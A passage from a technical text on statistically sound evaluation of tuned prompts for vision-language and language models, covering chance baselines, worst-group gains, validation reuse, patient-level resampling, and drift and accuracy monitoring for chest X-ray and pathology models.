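where Δ_i is prompt i's original gain and Δ*_{i,r} is its gain in resample r. Prompts that succeed on the same examples rise and fall together from one draw to the next, so the baseline accounts for their correlation automatically. The 95th percentile of the maxima is the noise ceiling. The share of maxima at least as large as the observed best gain is the p-value of an older statistical test called the Reality Check.

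Here are the results for the worst-group gain, in percentage points:

| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best gain | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Chance baseline | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Noise ceiling | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| p-value | 0.74 | 0.014 | 0.13 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than chance alone would give on average. On MultiNLI, the best gain was almost three times the chance baseline and above the noise ceiling.

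The CivilComments result doesn't prove that all 36 prompts were useless, because a real gain of 3 or 4 points would also have been below the ceiling. The results without groups are more informative. On the whole test set, the best gain in balanced accuracy was 0.7 points, again slightly below its chance baseline, and five prompts did significantly worse than the seed after correction for the number of comparisons. The prompts changed the model's answers mainly by making it more or less likely to call a comment toxic, which reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

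The baseline can be too high if many candidates are clearly worse than the seed, because step 5 treats them as equal to it and so overstates their chance of scoring highest. If most prompts in the pool are poor, a best gain slightly below the noise ceiling may still be real.

### Gains in the worst group

A prompt can help the weakest group without raising the lowest score by the same amount, because another group may become the weakest. This happened with a GEPA prompt in the six-language task:

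| Balanced accuracy | Seed | GEPA prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 72.1 | 78.2 |
| German | 77.7 | 74.5 |
| Lowest of the six languages | 72.1 | 74.5 |

Amharic gained 6.1 points, but the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 because German was now the lowest. Only the Amharic gain was significant. The worst-group gain can never exceed the gain in the group that scored lowest under the seed prompt, since the new minimum is at most that group's new score.

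The GEPA prompt did more than make the model report toxicity more often. On Amharic comments, it caught 85% of the toxic ones with a false alarm rate of 29%, while one of the strictness edits caught 76% with a false alarm rate of 30%.

The smaller figure, 2.4 points, may hide a success if German's 3.2-point drop is noise, as Marchenko and Somov treat it. The drop's 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 6.2 points, so it would be significant on its own but not after correcting for testing six languages. If the drop is real, the lowest score rose by only 2.4 points. Both gains are worth reporting because the best prompt for Amharic speakers may not be the one that most improves the lowest score.

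Dividing a test set into groups also makes gains harder to detect. Marchenko and Somov assigned the MultiNLI examples to groups at random. On the whole test set, 17 of the 22 optimiser prompts showed significant gains. With ten random groups, the typical number was zero. The examples, answers and average gain were unchanged, but each group had only a tenth of the examples, so the confidence intervals were about three times (√10) as wide. A null result from ten small groups may therefore mean only that the groups were too small to detect a gain.

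The worst group may also differ from one sample to the next. On CivilComments, a typical prompt's worst group stayed the worst in only 47% of the resamples, compared with more than 90% on the other two tasks. When the worst group changes this easily, each prompt's score may come from a different identity group, which gives chance more ways to raise the best score among many prompts. For the same number of prompts, the chance baseline on CivilComments was about twice that on MultiNLI.

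Four prompts had a significant gain in the group that was initially the worst. Marchenko and Somov ran them unchanged on two other models, both about as accurate as Gemma with the seed prompt:

| Prompt and group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GEPA prompt, Amharic | +6.1 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| Second GEPA prompt, Amharic | +5.5 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| APE prompt, "verbatim" genre | +3.2 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
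| GEPA prompt, "verbatim" genre | +3.8 | −2.4 | 0.0 |

None of the gains held on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B. In the "verbatim" genre, the APE prompt caused significant losses on both models, and the GEPA prompt caused one on GPT-4o-mini. Luck in choosing the prompts can't explain these losses, because it would only make a gain shrink towards zero on another model. A better explanation is that the prompts correct errors specific to Gemma. The image prompts of Liu and colleagues kept part of their lead after a change of model, but that was a lead in overall accuracy over another optimiser's prompt. Gains in a model's weakest group may depend more on that model's particular mistakes, although four prompts are too few to establish this.

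### Seven checks for a reported gain

Marchenko and Somov recommend seven checks for anyone who reports a worst-group gain:

1. Calculate the gain on the whole test set without groups, and the accuracy on the weaker of the two classes. This shows whether the prompt changed the answers and whether it helped overall.
2. Repeat the comparison with random groups to see whether they give the same result as the real ones.
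3. Give the number of prompts, the chance baseline and the noise ceiling next to the best gain.
4. Report how often the worst group stays the worst when the examples are resampled.
5. State the number of groups and the width of the confidence intervals, and try a different number of groups.
6. Give the gain in the initially worst group next to the worst-group gain.
7. Run the prompt on another model and report the difference between its effects on the two models.

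The first six checks need only the recorded answers, and the seventh cost Marchenko and Somov less than $2.50 per benchmark. Intuition is a poor substitute for them, even among people who work with such data, because only five of the 18 predictions that Marchenko and Somov registered before their later experiments held fully. Four held in part and nine failed.

They also recommend stating the rule used to pick the final prompt, because the rule can determine the result. They simulated 72 ways of choosing a prompt for MultiNLI from validation data. Rules without a length penalty picked a prompt with a significant worst-group gain in 75% of the draws on average, while rules that penalised prompts of more than 300 words never did. The best prompt had 554 words, so the penalty lowered its score by 6.4 points, more than the 5.2-point difference between the best and worst prompts in the pool.

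### SIREN

The chance baseline shows how large a gain luck alone could produce. SIREN, a method from Zhang and colleagues, is designed to give a score free of that luck. It starts after the search has produced a shortlist of prompts, and it needs labelled examples that the search didn't use.

SIREN splits these examples at random into two halves. On the first half, it gives each prompt k a score between 0 and 1, then turns the scores into weights q_k using a softmax with temperature τ. On the second half, it gives each prompt a new score t_k and computes the weighted average Σ_k q_k t_k. SIREN repeats this with ten random splits and averages the results. A prompt that was lucky on the first half gets a higher weight, but its luck doesn't carry over to the second. The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap that accounts for how a different sample would have changed both the second-half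 scores and the weights.

SIREN works well in simulations, where the true accuracy is known. With 50 equally good prompts and 500 questions, a conventional 95% interval around the winning prompt's score contained its true accuracy only 49% of the time, while SIREN's interval contained it 94% of the time.

The evidence from real models is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open models on maths and law questions, using two search methods and four budgets. They compared the winner's score and SIREN's estimate with the accuracy of SIREN's own rule, which picks a prompt at random with the probabilities q_k. The winner's score was higher than this accuracy by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's average error was between −0.20 and +0.08 points. However, they set τ to 1, so a prompt that is 10 points more accurate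 than another gets only about 1.1 times its weight, and the rule picks almost evenly from the shortlist. The winner's gap can therefore include a real advantage over the average shortlisted prompt as well as luck.

When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the expected result of its own selection rule, the mean absolute error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Each correctly showed whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases. This comparison favours the winner's score because it treats the accuracies measured on the full set of questions as the true ones, so any luck in the highest of them doesn't count as an error. These experiments therefore don't show how much of the 1.0 to 3.1 points was luck.

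SIREN's score also describes a mixture of prompts, but most users will deploy only one. They can more easily interpret that prompt's accuracy on examples used in neither the search nor the final choice.

### Searches that reuse the validation set

Many optimisers score every round of revisions on the same validation examples. Hu and Tang studied this on text tasks by having Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four revisions and kept the best one if it beat the current prompt. They measured real accuracy on a separate set of 600 examples.

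After the first rewrite of a one-sentence seed prompt, only 4% to 39% of revisions were real improvements. This makes the winner's curse worse, because a harmful revision is accepted only when chance makes it score higher than the current prompt. For example, if a revision is truly 3.65 points worse and the test has a standard error of 3.65 points, it would still score higher 16% of the time, and in those cases it would look about 1.9 points better on average.

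In their preregistered main experiment, the final prompt's score on the examples used for selection exceeded its real accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 examples and by 1 to 5 points with 256. They also tested GEPA, with Qwen3.5-4B answering the questions. The table shows GEPA's gains with 16 validation examples on sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K).

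| Starting prompt | Task | Gain on validation examples | Gain on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Seed | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Seed | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Best earlier prompt | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Best earlier prompt | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |

When GEPA started from a prompt that was already good, almost all of the reported gain was luck. With 256 validation examples, the two gains differed by at most 3 points in every one of these settings.

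A larger validation set made the reported gain more accurate, but it didn't always lead to a better prompt. GEPA's real gains were no larger with 256 examples than with 16. Scoring each prompt on more examples used up the budget faster, so GEPA tried far fewer prompts. MIPROv2, which tests a fixed list of instructions, did benefit from the larger set. Its real gain on TREC was 5.8 points with 16 examples and 11.4 with 256.

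Reusing the same examples lets luck accumulate over the rounds, but it also makes a prompt with a lucky score harder for the next revision to beat. With 16 examples, gains accepted in the first round were about 9 points too high on average. Gains over a prompt that had already won a round were only 5.2 points too high, compared with the 9.7 predicted by the model for fresh examples. The total overestimate still reached 13.6 points after 11 to 20 rounds.

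Scoring the seed and the current prompt on 64 examples that the search never used removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of only a few points would take a few hundred such examples. Stricter rules for accepting a revision didn't solve the problem. Requiring a statistically significant improvement lost 7 to 12 points of real gain on TREC because it also rejected good revisions.

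### Applying the method to images

For images, the groups can be cameras, hospitals or skin tones. If they are cameras, the worst-group gain is how much the tuned prompt raises the lowest accuracy across the cameras. The six steps of the chance baseline stay the same, except that the resampling draws whole patients instead of single images. Errors on one patient's images tend to be correlated, so drawing single images at random would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

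The solution is to draw patients instead of images. If the test contains 300 patients, each resample draws 300 patients with replacement and includes all of a patient's images each time that patient is drawn. Every prompt is still scored on the same resample. Skin tone is fixed for each patient, so the program can draw patients separately within each skin-tone group. If the groups are cameras and some patients have images from two of them, it must draw from all the patients together, or it would separate those patients' images. For the same reason, it shouldn't draw diseased and healthy images separately if one patient can have both.

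With m images per patient, the variance of the measured gain increases by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between images of the same patient in how the two prompts' results differ. Suppose there are 1,200 images, four for each of 300 patients, and ρ is 0.5. The factor is 2.5, so the images are worth only about 480 independent ones. If the prompts disagree with the seed on 20% of the images, the best of 20 equally good prompts with independent errors would gain 3.8 points by chance. Drawing single images would give a baseline of 2.4 points, and a lucky gain of 3 points would look better than chance.

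Luck is a more serious problem in small groups. If the 104 skin images in *Prompt Triage* were divided equally among three skin tones, each group would have about 35. At the same rate of disagreement, the best of 20 prompts would gain about 14 points by chance in a group of that size.

A rough calculation can also estimate the luck in the best-of-four results in *Prompt Triage*. If each tuned prompt gave different results from the seed on 30% of the 104 images, the best of four prompts that were no better than the seed would appear to gain about 5.5 points by chance. The best prompts for diagnosis gained about 15 points on average, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

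When a test includes several hospitals, the way the program resamples depends on which hospitals the result should cover. To estimate the gain at the tested hospitals, it draws patients separately within each one. To estimate the gain at other hospitals, it has to draw whole hospitals, with all their patients, because a hospital's scanner or way of labelling can affect every image taken there. This requires many hospitals. With only three, one resample in nine would consist of the same hospital drawn three times, and thousands more images from those three wouldn't show how much the gain varies elsewhere.

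## Detecting changed inputs without labels: chest X-ray monitoring

After a hospital starts using a tuned prompt, new images come without labels, and a new scanner or disease can change how they look. Statistical tests can detect such a change from the images alone. Chest X-rays are useful for studying these tests because the COVID-19 pandemic changed them at a known time. The tests detected that change, but a positive result was weak evidence that accuracy had fallen.

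### Three tests for a difference

Each test compares a reference sample, such as images from the development distribution, with a sample of new images. It gives a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as large a difference if both samples came from the same source.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares embeddings. It uses a kernel k(z, z′), often exp(−‖z − z′‖² / σ), which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. With m reference embeddings z_i and n new embeddings z′_j, the estimate is

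MMD² = Σ_{i≠j} k(z_i, z_j) / (m(m − 1)) + Σ_{i≠j} k(z′_i, z′_j) / (n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ_{i,j} k(z_i, z′_j) / (mn)

The first two terms are the average similarity within each sample, and the last is twice the average similarity between the samples. If the samples come from the same source, the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, a program pools the embeddings, repeatedly shuffles them into two new groups and recalculates MMD² each time. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give an MMD² at least as large as the original. Images of the same patient should stay together during shuffling.

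Another test trains a classifier to tell old images from new ones. The program trains it on half of each sample and measures its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess. Suppose it gets 56% right on 1,000 held-out images, half of them old and half new. The standard error under guessing is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0158

so the result is 0.06 / 0.0158, or 3.8 standard errors above chance. The images have almost certainly changed, but this says nothing about harm. The classifier could reach 56% by using a new date stamp in the corner of the image, or by using a blur that hides small tumours. With 100,000 held-out images, an accuracy of only 50.6% would also be 3.8 standard errors above chance.

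The remaining test compares the model's outputs. For each class, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

Z = max_v |F_old(v) − F_new(v)|

where F(v) is the share of images to which the model gives that class a probability of at most v. With K classes there are K tests, so a cautious program raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/K. This is the Bonferroni correction. If the model gives answers without probabilities, a chi-squared test can compare how often it gives each answer.

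### Early results on altered photographs

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. They made changes such as adding noise, rotating images and removing part of one class, then counted how often each test detected a change at the 5% significance level. The table shows detection rates in percent for different numbers of new images.

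| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20 | 43 | 53 | 61 |
| Old-or-new classifier | 1 | 21 | 42 | 51 |
| Output probabilities | 19 | 47 | 65 | 70 |

Comparing output probabilities worked best overall, and a deployed classifier already produces them. The old-or-new classifier did badly with few images because it had to use half of them for training. Faint noise was hard to detect even with 10,000 images.

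Some of the detected shifts were harmless. In one test, the old images showed objects from angles between 0° and 175°, and the new ones showed them from the other side. The tests detected the difference, but the model's accuracy didn't fall. They also found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

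Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking whether a shift is harmful by labelling the images that the old-or-new classifier most confidently identifies as new. If the model does badly on them, the shift deserves concern. But these are the most unusual new images, so the model's accuracy on them can be much lower than on the whole stream.

### Changes in scanners, patients and disease rates

In medical images, the best test depends on what has changed. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues used two chest X-ray datasets, a set of mammograms and a set of retinal photographs. They changed the disease rate, the scanners or the share of women in the new sample, and repeated each test 200 times. For the chest X-rays, they compared 2,000 reference images with 100 to 1,000 new ones.

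Output tests were better at detecting a change in the disease rate, and embedding tests at detecting changes in scanners or patients. On the chest X-rays, output tests detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women, no better than the false-alarm rate. MMD on embeddings from self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, detected 85% of these changes on average with 250 new images and all of them with 1,000. In some tests, a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs did as well as or better than the specialised medical ones. A combination of output and embedding tests detected more than 80% of nearly every type of shift with 1,000 images.

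Roschewitz and colleagues then used the same data to identify the type of shift:

1. Estimate the new disease rate from the model's output probabilities.
2. Resample the reference images to match that rate.
3. Compare the embeddings again. If the difference is no longer significant, attribute the shift to the disease rate alone.
4. If it is still significant, the appearance of the images has changed. Compare the outputs again to see whether the disease rate has changed too.

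With 500 new images, the procedure correctly identified a change in the disease rate 85% of the time and a change of scanner 89% of the time, on average. Distinguishing these changes is useful when a tuned prompt makes the model report disease more readily, because that prompt can lose its advantage when disease becomes rarer. Using the procedure with a generative VLM requires the model's probabilities for answers such as "yes" and "no", not just the words.

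Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, got a different ranking with 130,486 retinal images, where their old-or-new classifier did best. With 500 training images and 500 test images from each source, it detected every shift towards lower-quality images and every shift towards patients with other eye diseases. The classifier had hundreds more images to learn from than in the tests on small photographs, which partly explains the different ranking.

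A change in the proportion of male and female patients was much harder to detect. The classifier needed 30,000 training images from each source to detect it 79% of the time, and the other tests failed. Changes in the patient population can still greatly affect accuracy. Koch and colleagues also trained a model to detect diabetic eye disease, and it found between 50% and 79% of cases, depending on the ethnic group.

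### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken in a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020. They applied MMD to image embeddings, to a classifier's 14 outputs, and to both together. To look for the effect of COVID-19, they repeatedly compared 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier period, leaving a 30-day gap between the two periods.

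The combined test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay. The classifier's average AUROC hardly changed. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image with the finding than to a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Kore and colleagues also artificially changed the mix of patients. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when that increase reached 30%. When they raised the share of men, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images, even at the largest increase of 50%, but with 4,000 images it fell below 0.05 at an increase of 40%. A small hospital could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays, and meanwhile it would be using the prompt on the changed population.

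Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, monitored 90,581 chest X-ray studies at Massachusetts General Hospital from July 2019 to June 2021. Their score, MMC+, combines changes in image embeddings, in the model's outputs and in information about the patient and the scan. For each day, they compared the previous 30 days with a fixed reference period, October to December 2019. The score rose sharply in mid-March 2020 and did not return to its earlier level.

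The reference period explains part of the difference between the two studies. When the reference moves forward in time, as in the Canadian study, a lasting change eventually becomes part of the reference and the alarm stops. A slow change may never trigger an alarm. A fixed reference is more useful for a tuned prompt, because the original gain was measured on the development distribution and monitoring has to check whether the data still resemble it.

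Merkow and colleagues also checked whether the model's AUROC for each finding stayed within three standard deviations of its average in the reference period. These are the shares of 30-day windows in which it did:

| Finding | MMC+ below 10 | MMC+ of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 85% | 81% |
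| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 100% | 100% |

Detection of an enlarged heart deteriorated, but detection of lung opacity improved from May 2020. An average over all findings, such as the one that stayed stable in Canada, can hide such opposite changes. Merkow and colleagues describe a high score as a sensitive but not specific sign of a change in performance. The evidence linking the score to performance is weaker than the number of windows suggests, because neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days and nearly all the high scores followed a single event.

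### Why an alarm may not affect the answers

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changes in brightness. With samples of 200 images, MMD on embeddings raised an alarm in 97% of the tests, and MMD on outputs did so in 52%.

They then built a change that could not affect the answers at all. The last layer of their classifiers calculates its outputs as Wh + b, where h is the embedding, W a matrix of weights and b a fixed vector. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then

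W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b

Badea and colleagues added harmless changes of this kind directly to the embeddings. The embedding test raised an alarm in all six trials and the output test in none. For ordinary image changes, about 87% of the squared change in the embeddings in the median condition also had no effect on the five outputs they studied.

In CLIP, the class embeddings play the role of W, and they depend on the prompt. With all embeddings scaled to length one, the model chooses between two classes according to the log-odds

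ln(p_1 / p_2) = z · (t_1 − t_2) / τ

where z is the image embedding, t_1 and t_2 are the class embeddings and τ is the temperature. If a new scanner moves z by δ, the log-odds change by δ · (t_1 − t_2) / τ. Suppose τ is 0.01 and δ · (t_1 − t_2) is zero with the seed prompt but 0.01 with the tuned prompt. The scanner then has no effect on the seed's answers, while the tuned prompt's log-odds rise by 1, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 73%. An MMD test on the image embeddings would give the same result in both cases.

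Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, studied a real prompted VLM, PathGen-CLIP, which is a version of CLIP for microscope images of tissue. They used the prompt "An H&E image of a tumor patch" and a matching one for normal tissue. (H&E is a common tissue stain.) The reference images came from three hospitals with the same type of scanner, and the new images came from two hospitals with other scanners. The table compares batches of 5,000 new images with the reference images.

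| Measure | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, relative to normal variation | about 25 times | about 25 times |
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to normal variation | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

Mahalanobis distance is another measure of how far the new embeddings lie from the reference. It was twice as large for the fifth hospital as for the fourth, but accuracy fell only at the fourth.

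The confidence measure is the average of 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the predicted probability of a tumour. It moved in the same direction as AUROC at both hospitals, so it was a better warning sign than either distance. But the 20 batches from each hospital share a scanner and staining method, so the 40 batches are evidence from only two shifts. The measure would also miss a shift that made the model confidently wrong.

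### Monitoring images, questions and answers

A prompted VLM has three streams that a hospital can monitor separately. Rewriting the prompt usually leaves the image stream unchanged, because CLIP and models such as Qwen3-VL compute image embeddings before combining them with any text. A hospital can therefore use one image monitor for both the seed and the tuned prompt. Methods such as PromptSRC are exceptions because they also train prompt vectors inside the image network. With these methods, the hospital can monitor embeddings from a separate frozen image network instead.

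The monitor should embed the user's question without the tuned instruction, which is identical every time and could make very different questions look alike. Testing images and questions together is also worthwhile, because the way they are paired might change even if the overall mix of each stays the same. For example, users might start asking about fractures on scans where they used to ask about fluid. Separate tests would miss this change, but MMD on the joined image and question embeddings could detect it.

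It is difficult to decide in advance which changes in text to look for, because broadening a measure to catch unexpected changes makes it less sensitive. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes monitors that keep updating an estimate of what has changed. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, these monitors detected shifts faster than fixed monitors with the same false-alarm level.

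The answer stream depends on the images, the questions and the prompt. The simplest way to monitor it is to sort the answers into categories such as "present", "absent" and "invalid format", then use a chi-squared test to compare each category's share with its share in a set of reference answers. Each prompt needs its own reference answers, otherwise switching from the seed prompt to the tuned one will look like a shift. Random variation in generated answers also adds noise. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists this variation and changes in prompts among the problems that its monitoring framework does not yet cover.

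Answers can also change because the provider has updated the model. Running the same prompt regularly on a fixed set of old images distinguishes such an update from a change in the data. *Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) presents a suitable test, which checks whether two sets of responses to the same inputs have the same distribution and can be applied continuously. The test would be less useful for directly comparing a seed prompt with a tuned one, because their answers normally differ from the start.

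### Running the seed and tuned prompts side by side

A hospital can check whether a shift affects the choice between two prompts by running both on every new image and recording the disagreement rate d, the share of images on which their answers differ. This takes almost no extra computation with CLIP, because both prompts use the same image embedding. Running both prompts on a generative VLM roughly doubles the computation, so a random sample of images may be more practical.

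The disagreement rate limits how much the choice of prompt can matter. The two prompts can differ in accuracy only on images where they give different answers, so

−d ≤ accuracy of tuned − accuracy of seed ≤ d

Suppose the tuned prompt was 6 points better than the baseline prompt on development data, and the two prompts disagree on only 2% of the new images. The gain on the new images can't exceed 2 points, so we know without any labels that at most a third of the original gain remains. A high disagreement rate is less informative, because it doesn't show which prompt is right.

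Either a rise or a fall in the rate is a reason to investigate. The tuned prompt in the earlier example raises detection of diseased scans from 60% to 85% but lowers the share of healthy scans cleared from 90% to 75%. If the model still flags every scan that it flagged with the seed prompt, the two prompts give different results on 25% of diseased scans and 15% of healthy ones.

| Share of patients with the disease | Disagreement | Seed accuracy | Tuned accuracy |
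|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 75% | 80% |
| 10% | 16% | 87% | 76% |

When the disease becomes rarer, disagreement falls slightly while the tuned prompt goes from 5 points ahead to 11 points behind. A monitor that treated lower disagreement as good news would miss the problem. To test whether the rate has changed, calculate

z = (d_new − d_old) / √(d(1 − d)(1/n_old + 1/n_new))

where d is the rate in both samples combined. With 1,000 images in each sample, the fall from 20% to 16% gives z = −2.3. That is just enough for a single test at the 5% level, but not for a monitor that repeats the test every week.

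*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement in a related way. Its method, D3M, trains a classifier whose last layer represents uncertainty about its own weights. D3M samples many alternative predictions from this layer and records the largest disagreement with the main prediction. It repeats this on many samples of held-out development data to find the normal range, then raises an alarm if new data give a value above, for example, the 95th percentile.

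The same calibration works for two prompts, with limits at both ends of the range. The reference set should consist of examples not used in the prompt search and be much larger than each new batch. Resampling the reference set accounts for chance variation in the new batch but not in the reference set itself, so if both contained 1,000 images, the false-alarm rate would be about 17% instead of 5%.

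D3M's theoretical guarantees don't apply to comparing a seed prompt with a tuned one, because D3M looks for the largest disagreement among many sampled predictions and the two prompts provide only one comparison. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes Detectron, which trains a second model to disagree with the deployed one on the new data. Two prompts for the same VLM share its vision encoder and may fail together. If a new scanner blurs the lesions so much that both prompts always lead to the answer "absent", disagreement drops to zero even though the model has become useless. The unbroken run of "absent" answers would reveal the failure, so a hospital should monitor the answers as well as the disagreement.

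Disagreement may also change for reasons unrelated to correctness. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) warns of this when comparing two models' responses without correct answers. For VLMs, the program should at least treat "Yes." and "Yes, there is fluid" as the same answer when counting disagreements.

### False alarms and repeated testing

A hospital that tests images, questions, answers and disagreement every week runs 208 tests a year. At the 5% significance level, it should expect about ten false alarms even if nothing changes. The alarms may come in clusters if every test uses the same reference sample, because an unusual reference sample makes successive batches look different.

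With a fixed schedule of tests, the Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false alarm, as in the monitoring procedure of *Deciding When to Decide* (2026). For 208 tests, a p-value must be at most 0.05/208, or about 0.00024, to raise an alarm. The old-or-new classifier with 56% accuracy on 1,000 images would still raise one, but detecting smaller shifts would take more data. An MMD test would also need at least 4,159 shuffles. With 999, as in the study by Badea and colleagues, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the test could never raise an alarm.

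Betting-based tests allow a check after every image without a fixed schedule. Suppose the two prompts normally disagree on a share d_0 of the images. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that disagreement has risen:

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ(D_t − d_0))

W_t is the money after image t, D_t is 1 if the prompts disagree on that image and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the true rate is still d_0, the bet is fair and the money doesn't grow on average. The probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the monitoring lasts, so setting the alarm at 20 units keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%.

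For example, let d_0 be 20% and λ be 0.625. Each disagreement multiplies the money by 1.5 and each agreement by 0.875. If the true disagreement rate has risen to 30%, the money grows by about 2.9% per image in the long run and takes roughly 106 images to reach 20 units. This is the best possible bet for a rise to exactly 30%, so detection will usually take longer when the new rate is unknown. A second bet in the opposite direction would detect a fall in the rate. Each bet would then need to reach 40 units to keep the total false-alarm chance at 5%.

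The guarantee requires the correct d_0. If the hospital estimates it as 20% but it is really 21%, a sensitive monitor will eventually raise an alarm even though nothing has changed. Using the upper end of a confidence interval for d_0 protects against this in the upward test but slows detection. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) addresses the same problem for tests that keep reusing one reference sample.

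In *What Changed?* (2026), a betting test had no false alarms on simulated data streams but took 20% longer to detect a change. The test's guaranteed limit on the probability of a false alarm applies only until the first alarm. If the hospital then resets the monitor, it has to divide the permitted probability among the restarts.

These corrections reduce alarms when nothing has changed, but not alarms about real, harmless changes. To reduce those, a hospital could require two different signals to agree. In the experiments in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which mostly used tabular data, adding a second test raised the share of harmless shifts that caused no alarm from 50% to 83%. The requirement can also suppress alarms about harmful shifts. For a tuned prompt, one reasonable rule would be to record every image alarm but start an urgent review only if the answers or the disagreement rate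 has also changed.

Even then, Koch and colleagues recommend looking for the cause and the likely effect on performance before changing anything. A new scanner and a new patient population require different responses, and some shifts require none. To find out which prompt is now better, the hospital needs correct answers for some of the images on which the two prompts disagree. It also needs occasional labels when there is no alarm, because a new guideline can move the threshold for a diagnosis and make the model's answers wrong without changing the images, questions, answers or disagreement rate.

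## Estimating accuracy on new data with few or no labels

A hospital that knows its images have changed still doesn't know how accurate its prompt is on the new ones. Several methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled data, often to within a few percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large drop in accuracy, but it may be too imprecise to measure the gain from tuning a prompt, which is often only a few points too. Tuning can also distort the confidence scores that many of these methods use. A few hundred labelled examples are still the most dependable evidence for comparing a tuned prompt with its seed prompt.

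### Average thresholded confidence

The simplest method counts how many of the model's answers are confident. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, call it average thresholded confidence (ATC). It has three steps:

1. Run the model on labelled development examples that played no part in training. Record a confidence score s(x) for each, such as the highest class probability.
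2. Find the threshold t at which the share of examples scoring below t equals the model's error rate.
3. Run the model on the new, unlabelled data. The share of examples scoring below t is the estimated error rate there.

Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 development images, and exactly 800 images have a confidence above 0.62. The threshold is then 0.62. If 71% of the new images score above it, the estimated accuracy is 71%. The model may be wrong on some images above the threshold and right on some below it, but the estimate is still correct if these two groups are the same size in the new data.

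Garg and colleagues compared ATC with other estimates, including average confidence, which is the mean of each example's highest class probability. They first adjusted the probabilities by temperature scaling, which fits one constant on development data so that confidence matches accuracy there. The table shows the estimates' average error, in percentage points, for an image classifier.

| Change in the data | Average confidence | ATC |
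|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images from other places and times | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The last three rows use groups of ImageNet classes. "New kinds" means that the test examples come from the same class but from subgroups absent from training. For example, a model might learn "dog" from terriers and be tested only on hounds. ATC was still the best method there, but its error of 11 to 18 points is larger than the gain from most prompt searches.

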